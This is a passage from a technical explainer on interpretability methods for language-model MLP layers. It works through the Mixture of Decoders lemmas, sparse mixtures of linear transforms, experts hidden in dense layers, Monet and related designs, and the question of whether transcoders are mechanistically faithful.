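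The features were distributed mostly as one would expect. Most layers from 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 features, and the last layer received 0.9 on average. Layer 3 also received 13.8 despite its low error, presumably because an early feature can contribute to many later layers. The first 27 layers all became more accurate, while the last nine all became less accurate, by up to 2.2 points. Fixing the total number of features also simplifies the computation. Together with a decoder that processes only the active features, this made each training step 2.9 times as fast as in the baseline.

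In further runs, doubling the number of features lowered the FVU by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9%. At the second rate, moving the budget between layers lowers the FVU about as much as using 17% more active features. If these rates held well beyond the tested range, halving the FVU would take about 76 times as many features, or about 200 times as many active ones.

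## How does a Mixture of Decoders stay sparse and keep full rank?

Every transcoder described so far, including the cross-layer ones, builds its output from single directions, and a linear bypass adds only one map, which is the same for every token. The Mixture of Decoders (MxD), which Oldfield and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, instead switches whole linear maps on and off, and each map can reach every direction of the output.

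### From features to experts

An MxD processes the layer's input x along two paths. The first computes hidden units in the same way as the original layer:

z = f(Eᵀx)

The layer has as many hidden units as the original (3,072 in GPT-2 small) and uses the same nonlinearity, f, without a sparsity constraint on these units. The encoder E starts from random weights and is trained together with the other parameters.

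The second path is a gate:

a = S(Gᵀx)

G has one column for each of N experts, so Gᵀx gives every expert a score. The function S sets all but the K largest scores to zero, along with any negative ones. The remaining scores are the experts' coefficients.

Each expert n has a decoder matrix Wₙ with H rows and O columns, which maps the hidden units to an output. The MxD adds up the experts' outputs, weighted by their coefficients:

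ŷ = Σₙ aₙWₙᵀz

Only K terms of this sum are nonzero. With K = 32, the output is a weighted sum of 32 complete linear maps of z.

Training works much as it does for a transcoder, except that Oldfield and colleagues minimise the squared error relative to the size of the layer's real output. They trained on 480 million tokens of web text.

Many large language models contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a gate sends each token to a few of the layer's separate MLPs, called experts. Developers use these layers to add weights to a model without a proportional increase in computation. An MxD uses the same idea to make an existing layer easier to interpret, which requires far more experts.

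### The parameter problem

An expert that has to serve many kinds of input can't specialise. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), an earlier paper led by Oldfield, shows this with a vision model fine-tuned with different numbers of experts. With 32 experts, one handled pictures of alligators, limousines and a quilt. With 256, many responded to a single class of image or one broader theme. Web text covers many more concepts than a set of labelled images, so Oldfield and colleagues wanted tens of thousands of experts per layer.

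Separate decoders make this impossible. For GPT-2 small they chose N = 21,490 experts, with H = 3,072 and O = 768. If each expert had its own full decoder, the decoders for one layer would hold

N × H × O = 21,490 × 3,072 × 768 ≈ 50.7 billion weights

which is about 400 times as many as the whole of GPT-2 small. For Llama-3.2-3B, where they used about 86,000 experts, the figure is 2.16 trillion.

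Even with unlimited memory, each expert's full decoder would have little training data. At K = 32, an average expert is active on about 715,000 of the 480 million training tokens, but each full decoder for GPT-2 small would have 2.4 million weights to learn.

### Giving all experts one decoder to share

One way to save weights is to treat the decoders as a single object. Chrysos (2026), in *Beyond Neuron-Level Sparsity*, notes that a set of linear experts naturally forms a tensor, here a three-way table with one number for each combination of expert n, hidden unit h and output coordinate o. Researchers can build this table from smaller ones and never store it in full.

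An MxD builds it from two matrices. D has H rows and O columns, like an ordinary decoder, and all the experts share it. C has one row of length O for each expert. The table's entry for n, h and o is the product

cₙₒ · dₕₒ

so expert n's decoder is D with each column multiplied by one number from the expert's row cₙ. In matrix form,

Wₙ = D diag(cₙ)

where diag(cₙ) is the square matrix with the entries of cₙ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

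The two matrices together hold O(N + H) weights. For GPT-2 small that is 768 × (21,490 + 3,072), or about 18.9 million, roughly 2,700 times fewer than the full table. The encoder and the gate add almost as many, for a total of 37.7 million.

Oldfield and colleagues chose N so that the MxD would have the same number of weights, 37.7 million, as a transcoder with 24,576 features. Each expert adds 768 weights in the gate and 768 in C, exactly as many as a transcoder feature adds in its encoder and decoder. The MxD has about 3,000 fewer experts than the transcoder has features, and it uses the weights this saves for 3,072 dense hidden units. Each expert's full decoder comes almost entirely from weights that it shares with all the others.

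### Why each expert keeps the rank of D

Sharing could have made the experts weak, as low-rank factorizations do. The first of the two lemmas in the paper rules this out. If no entry of cₙ is zero, then

rank(Wₙ) = rank(D)

The rank of D is the dimension of the set of all vectors Du, where u can be any vector of length O. The rank of the expert's matrix Wₙ is the dimension of the set of all vectors Wₙv = D(diag(cₙ)v). If cₙ has no zero entry, we can make diag(cₙ)v equal any u by choosing v to be u with each coordinate divided by the matching entry of cₙ. The two sets are therefore the same, so Wₙ and D have the same rank.

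Each zero in cₙ sets one column of D to zero, which lowers the rank by at most one. Trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so requiring cₙ to have no zeros is a mild condition. In GPT-2 small, D has 3,072 rows and 768 columns, so it can have rank 768. If it does, and no cₙ contains a zero, every expert also has rank 768.

The lemma fits a more general rule that the rank of an entry-by-entry product of two matrices is at most the product of their ranks. The rule appears in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of methods for fine-tuning with few weights. An expert's decoder is the entry-by-entry product of D and a matrix whose rows are all cₙ. That matrix has rank 1, so the expert's rank can't be higher than D's, and by the lemma it isn't lower either. The review also describes HiRA, a fine-tuning method that relies on the same effect. It multiplies a low-rank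 update entry by entry with the model's frozen weights to give the update a high rank.

Oldfield and colleagues also measured the rank of the first 2,000 trained experts across four language models. On average, it was 99% of the maximum, or about 760 out of 768 for GPT-2 small.

However, an expert with an entry of 0.001 in cₙ passes almost nothing to that output coordinate, yet the entry counts as much towards the rank as a larger one would. As with the singular values earlier, it also matters how evenly an expert acts across directions, which the lemma doesn't address.

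### The same output in a cheaper form

The second lemma says that the sum over experts equals a much simpler expression:

Σₙ aₙWₙᵀz = (Cᵀa) ⊙ (Dᵀz)

As before, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. To see why the two sides agree, substitute Wₙ = D diag(cₙ). Each expert's output becomes

Wₙᵀz = diag(cₙ)Dᵀz = cₙ ⊙ (Dᵀz)

The vector Dᵀz is the same for every expert, so we can factor it out of the sum. This leaves Σₙ aₙcₙ, which equals Cᵀa.

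A small example with two hidden units, two output coordinates and two experts illustrates both forms. Let D have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let z = (1, 1).

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scales cₙ | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) |
| Rows of Wₙ = D diag(cₙ) | (1, 1) and (3, 2) | (0.5, 4) and (1.5, 8) |
| Output Wₙᵀz | (4, 3) | (2, 12) |
| Coefficient aₙ | 1 | 2 |
| Contribution aₙWₙᵀz | (4, 3) | (4, 24) |

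The contributions add up to (8, 27). The second form never computes W₁ or W₂. It multiplies the shared output Dᵀz = (4, 6) entry by entry with the combined scales Cᵀa = 1 × (1, 0.5) + 2 × (0.5, 2) = (2, 4.5), which again gives (8, 27).

The first lemma also holds here. D has determinant −2, and the two experts' decoders have determinants −1 and −2, so all three matrices have rank 2. If the scales of expert 1 were (1, 0) instead, its decoder would have rows (1, 0) and (3, 0), and its rank would drop to 1.

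In GPT-2 small, the second form takes far fewer multiplications. Applying 32 separate decoders to z would take about 75 million per token, while applying the shared decoder takes 2.4 million and combining the scales of 32 experts takes about 25,000. Most of the remaining computation is in the gate, which takes about 16.5 million multiplications to score all 21,490 experts.

### What an expert can and can't do

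The second form changes how one should picture the experts. Write m for the shared output Dᵀz and s for the combined scales Cᵀa. Coordinate o of the output is then

ŷₒ = sₒmₒ

Every token goes through the same dense map, D, and an expert only scales the coordinates of D's output or flips their signs. Oldfield and colleagues describe D as a base transformation that the experts modulate. Their abstract correctly calls the experts "tens of thousands of specialized sublayers", but any two of these sublayers differ in just 768 numbers.

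On a single token, the output is a sum of K vectors, as in a transcoder. These vectors have the form aₙ(cₙ ⊙ m), so they change from token to token with m. With a fixed set of active experts, the outputs can therefore span all 768 dimensions, whereas a transcoder's outputs can span only K.

The Jacobian shows the same difference. As long as the same experts stay active, a small change in the input affects the output through

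J = diag(s)DᵀFEᵀ + Σ (cₙ ⊙ m)gₙᵀ, summed over the active experts

Here F is the diagonal matrix of slopes f′(eᵢ·x), and gₙ is expert n's column of the gate. The second term comes from the changing coefficients and has rank at most K, like the whole Jacobian of a transcoder. The first term comes from the dense path and can have rank 768 even at K = 1. Both s and F vary with the input, so, unlike in a skip transcoder, the difference between the Jacobians at two inputs can also have full rank.

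The sum of full-rank experts can have lower rank. For example, if two active experts with equal coefficients have the scales (1, 1) and (1, −1), the second coordinate cancels. But only an exact cancellation lowers the rank, and that is as unlikely as an exact zero in cₙ.

The two-dimensional layer from the discussion of skip transcoders shows the gain over a linear bypass. That layer returns x on the right half of the circle and −x on the left half. An MxD's shared map can return x using four ReLU units, two per coordinate, since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. The MxD then needs two experts, with scales (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a gate that selects the first on the right half and the second on the left. If the gate has a bias, it can give them the scores 1 + 0.01x₁ and 1 − 0.01x₁. The larger score is always within 1% of 1, so with K = 1 the squared error never exceeds 0.0001.

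A slightly different layer shows what the scales cannot do. Suppose it returns x on the right half of the plane and rotates x by 90 degrees on the left half. At the input (−1, 0), the correct output is (0, −1). If the shared map returns (−1, 0), no scale can change the second coordinate from 0 to −1. The dense hidden units would have to produce the rotation, so someone reading only the gate and the scales would not see it.

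The experts scale each coordinate of the residual stream separately, and these coordinates are at best somewhat privileged. If a concept corresponds to a direction spread over many coordinates, no fixed set of scales can double an output's component along that direction and leave all other directions unchanged. The experts can still scale any particular output correctly, but the scales needed differ between tokens.

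Circuit tracing is harder with an MxD because an expert has no fixed output direction, and so no virtual weights. Its effect on a later feature with input direction e is aₙ Σₒ cₙₒmₒeₒ, where m depends on the whole input. A researcher can look up when an expert is active and which coordinates it amplifies, but has to run the model to find its output. The hidden units used to compute m also stay dense, which is the main objection to treating an MxD as an explanation of the layer.

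### The expert that is always on

Oldfield and colleagues found that their trained MxDs tend to send every token through one shared expert. Its scales act as a baseline for the whole layer, and the other K − 1 active experts adjust it for each token. They compare this shared expert to the bypass of a skip transcoder. Unlike the bypass, which applies a fixed linear map to the input x, the shared expert applies one to the hidden units z, so it can contribute a nonlinear function of x.

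A shared expert provides little information about any particular token, so with K = 32 only 31 experts are informative. Some recent mixture-of-experts models include shared experts by design, on the theory that the remaining experts can then specialise more.

Researchers who don't want a shared expert can vary K, the number of active experts, during training. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M, Oldfield and colleagues drew K at random from between 16 and 48 instead of fixing it at 32. This largely removed the shared expert and barely raised the error. They don't explain why it works, but one plausible reason is that the model can no longer rely on a fixed number of experts alongside the shared one.

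### The gated version

Neither lemma depends on how the hidden units arise. An MxD can therefore imitate a gated layer simply by computing z the way that layer does. Write G_GLU for the layer's own gate matrix, to keep it apart from the gate G that selects experts. The output is then

ŷ = (Cᵀa) ⊙ Dᵀ( f(G_GLUᵀx) ⊙ Eᵀx )

For Llama-3.2-3B, which uses SwiGLU layers, this version had nearly ten times less error than MxDs with ungated hidden units.

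The formula contains two entry-by-entry products, and the inner one is itself a mixture of experts of a very limited kind. Let b = f(G_GLUᵀx) be the multipliers of the H hidden units. We can write the gated encoder as

b ⊙ (Eᵀx) = Σₕ bₕ(E diag(iₕ))ᵀx

where iₕ has a 1 in position h and zeros everywhere else. This is the MxD formula with the identity matrix in place of C. Each expert's scales contain a single nonzero entry, so the expert keeps one column of E and discards the rest, which leaves it with rank 1.

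If E has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and x = (1, 1), then Eᵀx = (4, 6). The first expert keeps only the first column of E and returns (4, 0), and the second keeps only the second column and returns (0, 6). With multipliers 1 and 2, their weighted sum is (4, 12). In the earlier example, by contrast, each expert affected both coordinates.

The whole gated layer, including the decoder, can be described in the same way. Neuron i is an expert that contributes f(gᵢ·x)(eᵢ·x)dᵢ, which is the rank-1 map dᵢeᵢᵀ applied to x and multiplied by the gate value. Shazeer describes the original GLU with a sigmoid as f, so each gate value lies between 0 and 1. All H experts can contribute at once, so the layer can still have full rank. If the layer is made sparse, it has the same rank limit as a transcoder.

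According to Oldfield and colleagues, two changes turn a gated encoder into an MxD-style layer. The first replaces the identity with a learned matrix without the zeros, which gives the experts full rank. The second replaces f with a function that produces sparse, nonnegative coefficients, which encourages the experts to specialise.

### Low-rank experts

The μMoE layers in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* solve the parameter problem differently. In place of an MLP's decoder, such a layer computes

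ŷ = Uᵀ( (Cᵀa) ⊙ (Dᵀz) )

This has the same form as an MxD, with an extra matrix U. C and D have R columns instead of O, where the researcher chooses R, and U maps the R products to the output. The layer needs R(N + H + O) weights. Expert n's decoder is D diag(cₙ) U, so its rank can't exceed R. When R = O and U is the identity matrix, the layer is an MxD.

For a fixed number of weights, a smaller R allows more experts. At the sizes used for GPT-2 small, 37.7 million weights, including the encoder and the gate, are enough for about 21,100 experts with R = 768, or 29,400 with R = 384.

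The μMoE paper argues that low rank is often acceptable. Its main evidence is that language and vision models trained from scratch with low-rank layers did about as well as ordinary models. The researchers also found that discarding the smaller half of the singular values in the MLP weight matrices of a trained vision model hardly changed its image classification accuracy. Imitating an existing layer is more demanding, since the rest of the model can't adapt to the replacement. Oldfield and colleagues found that reducing R in this setting made the model's predictions worse, even though they added experts to keep the number of weights constant.

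In the same experiment, even the low-rank versions preserved the model's predictions far better than transcoders did. Unlike transcoders, both the low-rank versions and MxDs keep the hidden units dense. Much of an MxD's advantage over a transcoder may therefore come from the dense hidden units, with the full rank of each expert adding a smaller improvement.

Full rank doesn't require many weights. A second kind of μMoE, based on a factorization called a tensor ring, gives each expert its own 4 × 4 matrix and shares all other weights among the experts. At GPT-2's sizes, such a layer could have experts of rank 768 with about 3.3 million decoder weights, less than a fifth of what an MxD uses. But its experts could differ in only 16 numbers each, compared with 768 in an MxD. How much experts can differ matters as much as their rank, but the lemma covers only rank.

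Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, describe a related architecture from Anthropic that keeps its maps low-rank but separate.

### Rescaling neurons instead of outputs

The closest relative of the MxD comes from work on fine-tuning. Zadouri, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing Mixture of Experts to the Limit*, wanted to adapt a language model to follow instructions without retraining its weights. They started from an existing method, (IA)³, that learns a few vectors and uses them to rescale activations inside the frozen model, including the hidden units of its MLP layers. Their Mixture of Vectors (MoV) learns several such vectors and mixes them anew for each token. In an MLP layer, this amounts to

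ŷ = Dᵀ( (Cᵀa) ⊙ z )

An MoV's formula differs from an MxD's only in where the scaling happens. An MoV scales the hidden units before the decoder, which is equivalent to scaling the rows of D, so its experts have the form diag(cₙ)D. An MxD scales the output after the decoder, which is equivalent to scaling the columns. With the numbers from the worked example, an MoV expert with scales (1, 0.5) halves the second neuron and returns (2.5, 4), while the MxD expert with the same scales halves the second output coordinate and returns (4, 3).

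Both kinds of expert can have the full rank of D, but in GPT-2 small an MoV expert needs 3,072 scales, one for each hidden unit, while an MxD expert needs 768. Oldfield and colleagues conclude that an MxD can have about four times as many experts for the same number of weights, but that ratio holds only for the weights in C. Each expert in either design also needs 768 gate weights, which reduces the advantage to 2.5 times.

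Scaling neurons still has advantages. The layer's nonlinearity acts on individual neurons, whereas the output coordinates have no comparable role. An MoV expert can also turn the output towards a new direction by favouring some neurons over others, and could produce a nonzero value in a coordinate where the neurons' contributions had cancelled. However, supplying tens of thousands of experts this way takes more resources than in a Mixture of Decoders.

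Zadouri and colleagues used fewer experts, between 10 and 60. Their mixture wasn't sparse, because its softmax gate gave every expert some weight on every token. With 30 experts, they trained parameters equal in number to 0.68% of the weights in a frozen 3-billion-parameter T5 model. The model averaged 60.6% on eight tasks it had not seen in training, compared with 60.1% after retraining all the weights and 52.9% with a single set of (IA)³ vectors. A modest number of learned rescalings therefore helped about as much as full retraining. The vectors also rescaled activations in the attention layers, so the result can't be attributed to the MLP layers alone.

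## What other ways are there to split a layer into sparsely used sublayers?

A Mixture of Decoders (MxD) can have tens of thousands of experts because they share almost all of their weights. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic instead give each expert its own weights but limit its rank, in a method they call a sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT). They say the method is still in development and warn that many of the results are incomplete.

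### A mixture of low-rank transforms

A MOLT computes

ŷ = Σₜ φ(gₜ·x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

Each term is one transform, which acts as an expert. The transform is active when the input x points far enough along the gate direction gₜ to pass the threshold bₜ; otherwise the function φ returns zero. The matrix Vₜ reduces x to r numbers, and Uₜ turns them into a vector of width O. The product of the two matrices is an O × O matrix of rank at most r.

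When r = 1, a transform contributes φ(gₜ·x − bₜ)(vₜ·x)uₜ, which is a gated-layer neuron with an added threshold. When r is larger, the transform is a sublayer that can read and write many directions at once.

Lindsey and colleagues train a MOLT on the same inputs and targets as a transcoder. The sparsity penalty multiplies each gate value by the Frobenius norm of UₜVₜ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). As in a transcoder, this factor stops training from lowering the penalty just by rescaling the weights.

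They got their best results by mixing transforms of different ranks. For every transform of rank 512, they used two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32, so each rank accounts for the same number of weights in U and V. With the total number of weights held constant, this worked better than giving every transform the same rank, although they did not explore the options fully.

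The average rank in this mixture is about 83, so the average transform needs roughly as many weights as 83 transcoder features. At the sizes used for GPT-2 small in the previous section, 37.7 million weights would be enough for about 300 transforms or 21,490 MxD experts.

### Addition as a rotation

MOLTs were motivated partly by arithmetic. In earlier work, the Anthropic team found that transcoders represent addition as a lookup table, with features for individual cases such as 6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10), where the sum ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues accept that this description is accurate in a sense, but argue that it misses structure in the model. Other research suggests that transformers arrange numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation can carry out an arithmetic operation.

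For example, suppose a model places the last digit n of a number on a circle, at an angle of 36n degrees. Adding 9 means rotating the point by 324 degrees. The digit 6 starts at 216 degrees and ends at 540, which is the same as 180, the position of 5. The same rotation works for every other starting digit. A MOLT could therefore compute all ten of these sums with one rank-2 transform that is active when the second number ends in 9. Ten such transforms would cover all 100 pairs of digits, whereas a lookup table might need 100 features.

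The lookup table is a finding about transcoders, while the rotation only illustrates what a MOLT could learn. Barez and colleagues also describe modular addition as a rotation that a MOLT can represent, but they don't report measuring this in a trained MOLT.

### How MOLTs compare with transcoders

Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders with equal numbers of weights on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The MOLTs had a significantly lower squared error at the same K. Even the smallest MOLTs beat transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. Those transcoders had 32 times as many weights, because each fourfold increase in compute doubled both the number of weights and the number of training steps. The largest transcoder had about 10 million features.

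The transcoders' error seemed to be levelling off at that size, while the MOLTs' error was not. The researchers note that poor tuning might explain the difference.

Comparing the methods at the same K also favours MOLTs, because ten transforms can write along 320 directions even at the lowest rank of 32, while ten features can write along only ten. The result shows that a MOLT needs fewer active parts for a given error, but not that the computation on each token is simpler.

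The team also tested whether the replacements respond to small input changes as the original layer does, by measuring the cosine similarity between their Jacobians and the original layer's. They used the 18-layer research model from their circuit-tracing work and had not yet repeated the test on Haiku. At the same K, MOLTs scored substantially higher than transcoders. Larger transcoders tended to score worse than smaller ones, while MOLTs' scores were more stable. The researchers consider this unsurprising, given the limit on the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian.

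### How MOLTs differ from the Mixture of Decoders

Lindsey and colleagues, who learned of the MxD when they published their own work, say the key difference in implementation is that their method uses separate low-rank matrices, while the MxD uses full-rank matrices that share weights. They suspect that low rank encourages transforms with narrower, more interpretable roles, but say they are not yet confident about the advantages of either design. Oldfield and colleagues argue for full rank because low-rank parts may not describe an existing layer well.

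The formulas also differ in a way that the MOLT comparison doesn't discuss. A MOLT transform acts directly on the layer's input x, while an MxD expert acts on the dense hidden units. For fixed gate values, a MOLT is therefore a linear map from x to the output, but an MxD is not.

Separate matrices let a MOLT approximate the two-dimensional layer that an MxD's scales could not handle, which returns x on the right half of the plane and rotates x by 90 degrees on the left half. The MOLT needs only two rank-2 transforms, the identity and the rotation. With JumpReLU gates, their scores can be 1 + 0.01x₁ and 1 − 0.01x₁, both with a threshold of 1, so only the correct transform is active on each side. For inputs on the unit circle, the squared error is then at most 0.0001.

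A MOLT has no hidden units to represent a curved function. Where the original layer's function curves sharply, a MOLT has to approximate it by switching between transforms or varying their strengths, whereas an MxD can represent some of the curvature with its dense units.

### Reading the transforms

The intended uses differ too. Lindsey and colleagues want to know how features before a layer become features after it, so they combine a MOLT with SAEs on the residual stream. If an earlier feature has output direction dⱼ and a later one has input direction eᵢ, transform t connects them with strength

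φ(gₜ·x − bₜ) eᵢ·(UₜVₜdⱼ)

Only the gate value depends on the token, so the transform works much like an attention head, which also applies a fixed matrix with a variable weight.

The conditions that activate transforms were about as interpretable as those that activate transcoder features. Higher-rank transforms tended to be active more often, but many still had a clear trigger, such as a period or Spanish text. The transforms' effects on their input were harder to interpret. The researchers looked for the pairs of SAE features that each transform connected most strongly, but the results were confusing, probably because of the same interference that affects virtual weights between transcoder features.

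They had more success with attribution graphs for particular prompts, in which SAE features are the nodes and transforms label the links. Some transforms performed recognisable computations, but others had no clear role or seemed redundant. In one graph, a "France" feature influenced a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform. Many other links ran through transforms that respond to common words such as "is". These graphs are more unwieldy than those built from transcoders. Barez and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that matrices are difficult to analyse.

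Lindsey and colleagues suggest another use, so far untested. They can rewrite the reconstruction error of an SAE after the layer as a sum over pairs of an earlier feature and a transform. A concept too rare to have its own feature might then appear as a common feature changed by a common transform. If so, some of the "dark matter" that SAEs leave unexplained would have a readable description.

### Are ordinary layers already mixtures of experts?

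MOLTs and MxDs impose sparsity on a layer, whereas *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) proposes that trained MLP layers already behave approximately like sparse mixtures of experts. The hypothesis is that a mixture with far fewer active neurons than the layer can closely match its output on the inputs the layer normally receives.

The last condition is essential. Boix-Adsera proves that the hypothesis fails even for a layer that copies its input if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all d directions. No mixture can copy such inputs to within a certain fixed error if it has fewer than d/2 active neurons and at most exp(cd) possible combinations of experts, where c is a small constant. The proof assumes a "hard" gate, which gives all active experts equal weight.

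The gate divides the inputs into regions, one for each combination of active experts. Within a region, the active neurons respond to fewer than d/2 directions of the input and ignore the rest. This would do little harm if the inputs in the region hardly varied in the ignored directions. But a region that thin contains a tiny share of Gaussian inputs, so covering most of the inputs would take too many regions.

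Real activations may be easier to handle because they seem to be approximately sparse in a dictionary, as work on SAEs suggests. Suppose each input combines at most k directions from a dictionary of m nearly orthogonal directions. Boix-Adsera proves that a mixture of m single-neuron experts, with k active at a time, can then approximate any linear map A.

In the construction, each expert handles one dictionary direction. For example, if k = 2 and the input is x = 3v₁ + 2v₅, where v₁ and v₅ are perpendicular unit vectors, the gate activates experts 1 and 5 with weight ½ each. Expert i computes 2(vᵢ·x)Avᵢ, so the weighted outputs are 3Av₁ and 2Av₅, which add up to Ax. If the directions are only nearly perpendicular, a small error remains, which Boix-Adsera expects to shrink as the dimension grows. Another theorem extends the result to some nonlinear functions, provided the interactions between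 dictionary directions are simple enough.

### Testing the hypothesis by distillation

Boix-Adsera tested this on the middle MLP layers of Pythia-70M, Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M. For each layer, Boix-Adsera trained two kinds of student to reproduce its output: a dense MLP with fewer neurons, and a mixture of single-neuron experts. The students were trained on about 4 million activations from Wikipedia text and tested on another 200,000. Mixtures for the two smaller models had 10,000 or 100,000 experts. Each mixture also had an always-active shared part with as many neurons as there were active experts.

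On real activations, the mixtures left a smaller fraction of the variance unexplained than dense students with the same number of active neurons. In some cases for Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M, a mixture matched a dense student with an eighth as many active neurons as the student.

Boix-Adsera then replaced the real activations with Gaussian inputs that had the same mean and covariance. The advantage of the mixtures almost disappeared, so it depends strongly on properties of the input distribution other than its mean and covariance.

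The comparison doesn't show whether the structure is in the layer's weights or only in its inputs. The theorem for sparse inputs covers any linear map, including a random one, so a mixture could approximate a layer whose weights have no special structure. Repeating the experiment with real activations and a randomly initialised layer would help to tell these explanations apart.

Each expert here is one neuron with one output direction, so this is neuron-level sparsity with a separate gate, and is less similar to an MxD than the word "experts" may suggest. Getting a low error also takes many active neurons. In Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions, the best mixture with 256 active neurons left 2.3% of the variance unexplained. Half of those neurons were in the shared part. Without a shared part, 256 active experts left 3.0% unexplained, even though such a mixture can in principle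 represent more functions. Boix-Adsera attributes the difference to the shared part making training easier. A person interpreting either mixture would have to consider far more units per token than the 32 in a typical transcoder.

Counting active neurons also leaves out the computation needed to choose them. To reduce this computation, Boix-Adsera built the gate from two smaller matrices, with an inner width of 128 for Pythia-70M. On real activations, this generally gave better results than an unrestricted gate. But with 100,000 experts, the gate still has about 12.9 million weights, roughly six times as many as the original layer. The mixture therefore needs more computation than the layer it imitates, even though it uses few neurons to produce each output.

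### Layers trained as small experts from the start

Developers can train a model with sparse layers from the start instead of approximating its layers afterward. This avoids reconstruction error because the sparse parts are the model's own, but it can't explain a model that already exists.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that in ordinary mixture-of-experts models, a probe using a single neuron inside an expert often predicts a concept almost perfectly, while single-neuron probes do much worse in dense models. The paper interprets this as a sign that sparse routing reduces superposition.

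*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with far more experts, 262,144 in every MLP layer. Storing that many experts separately would take too much memory, so each layer stores 512 versions of each half of an expert and combines them to form 512 × 512 experts. In one design, the first half computes the expert's hidden units and the second half maps them to the output. In the other, which performed better, the halves are the expert's left and right sides.

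Park and colleagues trained these models and ordinary dense models on 100 billion tokens each. The table gives the better Monet design's average scores on eight question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Parameters (dense / Monet) | Dense model | Monet |
|---|---|---|
| 770 million / 850 million | 46.3% | 45.3% |
| 1.3 billion / 1.4 billion | 48.4% | 47.8% |
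| 3.8 billion / 4.1 billion | 52.0% | 51.1% |

Monet scored about a point lower despite having slightly more parameters. By comparison, inserting SAE reconstructions of the MLP outputs into Gemma 2 2B lowered its average score from 57.1% to 47.3%.

The experts seem fairly specialised. One responds to "Bay" in place names and another to the same letters in "Bayesian". These are selected examples, but removing experts provides broader evidence. When Park and colleagues removed the experts associated with Python from a model trained on code, its score on Python problems fell by 30.6 percentage points, while its scores on five other languages fell by an average of 1.1. The separation was weaker for JavaScript, where removing the associated experts lowered the JavaScript score by only 9.1 points.

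Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reduces each expert to one neuron and removes its nonlinearity. The layer computes

ŷ = Σ sᵢ(eᵢ·x)dᵢ, summed over the selected neurons

where sᵢ is the gate's score for neuron i. Each of several parallel channels selects the eight neurons with the highest scores. The selection is the layer's only nonlinear step, so once the scores are fixed, the layer applies a linear map of rank at most eight per channel. To choose among many neurons cheaply, the gate adds scores from two short lists: 1,000 entries in each are enough to rank a million neurons. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the weights in these layers were active on a token.

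This is the r = 1 form of a MOLT with a different gate, and it has the same kind of rank limit as a transcoder. The limit matters less here because the layer doesn't have to reproduce a dense one, and the rest of the model can adapt to it during training. Schug trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and found that these layers lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, at several compute budgets. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, adding a nonlinearity back raised perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1 for the three nonlinearities tested. The comparisons used equal numbers of arithmetic operations, but training times may still differ because current hardware is much better suited to dense computation.

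Schug tested interpretability on a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories, examining combinations of active neurons instead of labelling neurons one by one. Similar combinations often occurred on related words. For example, the nearest matches for "dog" included other animals, and those for "Max" included other names. Schug also ran prompts such as "The turtle was" with the gate scores from a prompt about a different noun. This shifted the prediction towards the other noun's usual adjective, but only moderately, possibly because other parts of the model also store these associations.

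## Does a close match in output mean the same computation inside?

The accuracy measures used so far compare a sparse stand-in's output with the original layer's output, but they don't show whether the two compute it in the same way. Different sorting algorithms, for example, return the same sorted list, so you can't tell which one was used from the output alone. A stand-in is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its output by the same computation as the original layer.

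Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder could have zero error on its training text and still have learned a different function from the model's, so its output would be wrong on unfamiliar text. They hope to make this less likely by using varied training data and by training the transcoder to match every layer's output instead of only the final prediction, but neither guarantees faithfulness.

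This risk is specific to methods that model a computation. An SAE only describes a vector, so even a clumsy description need not mislead anyone about causes. A transcoder's weights also describe what causes what, and that description can be wrong.

### A transcoder that memorises

To show that this can happen, Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, started from a layer whose mechanism is fully known. The layer returns the absolute value of each input coordinate, which takes two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

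yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most coordinates of each training input are zero, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly these neurons.

Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that detects p and writes p:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

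Here λ and b are learned numbers. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. It would be correct if the original layer had memorised p, but the absolute-value function treats p like any other input.

Sparsity pressure makes the datapoint feature worthwhile. A hand-built version covers only the first three coordinates and nonnegative inputs, for which the correct output is a copy of the input. The datapoint feature has activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes (1, 1, 1). The feature for the first coordinate has activation ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), and the features for the other two follow the same pattern, so all three stay off when the input is p.

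| Input and correct output | Active features in the faithful version | Active features with the datapoint feature | Output with the datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

The unfaithful version uses two fewer active features whenever p appears, which lowers the sparsity penalty. It makes a large error when exactly two coordinates are nonzero. If each coordinate is nonzero on 1% of the other inputs, exactly two of the three are nonzero on only 0.03% of them, so the average error stays low.

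Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determined whether datapoint features formed. Ordinary training text also contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, so training could favour datapoint features in real transcoders too. Olah describes the note as very preliminary, and it doesn't measure how often this happens in language models.

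### Jacobian matching

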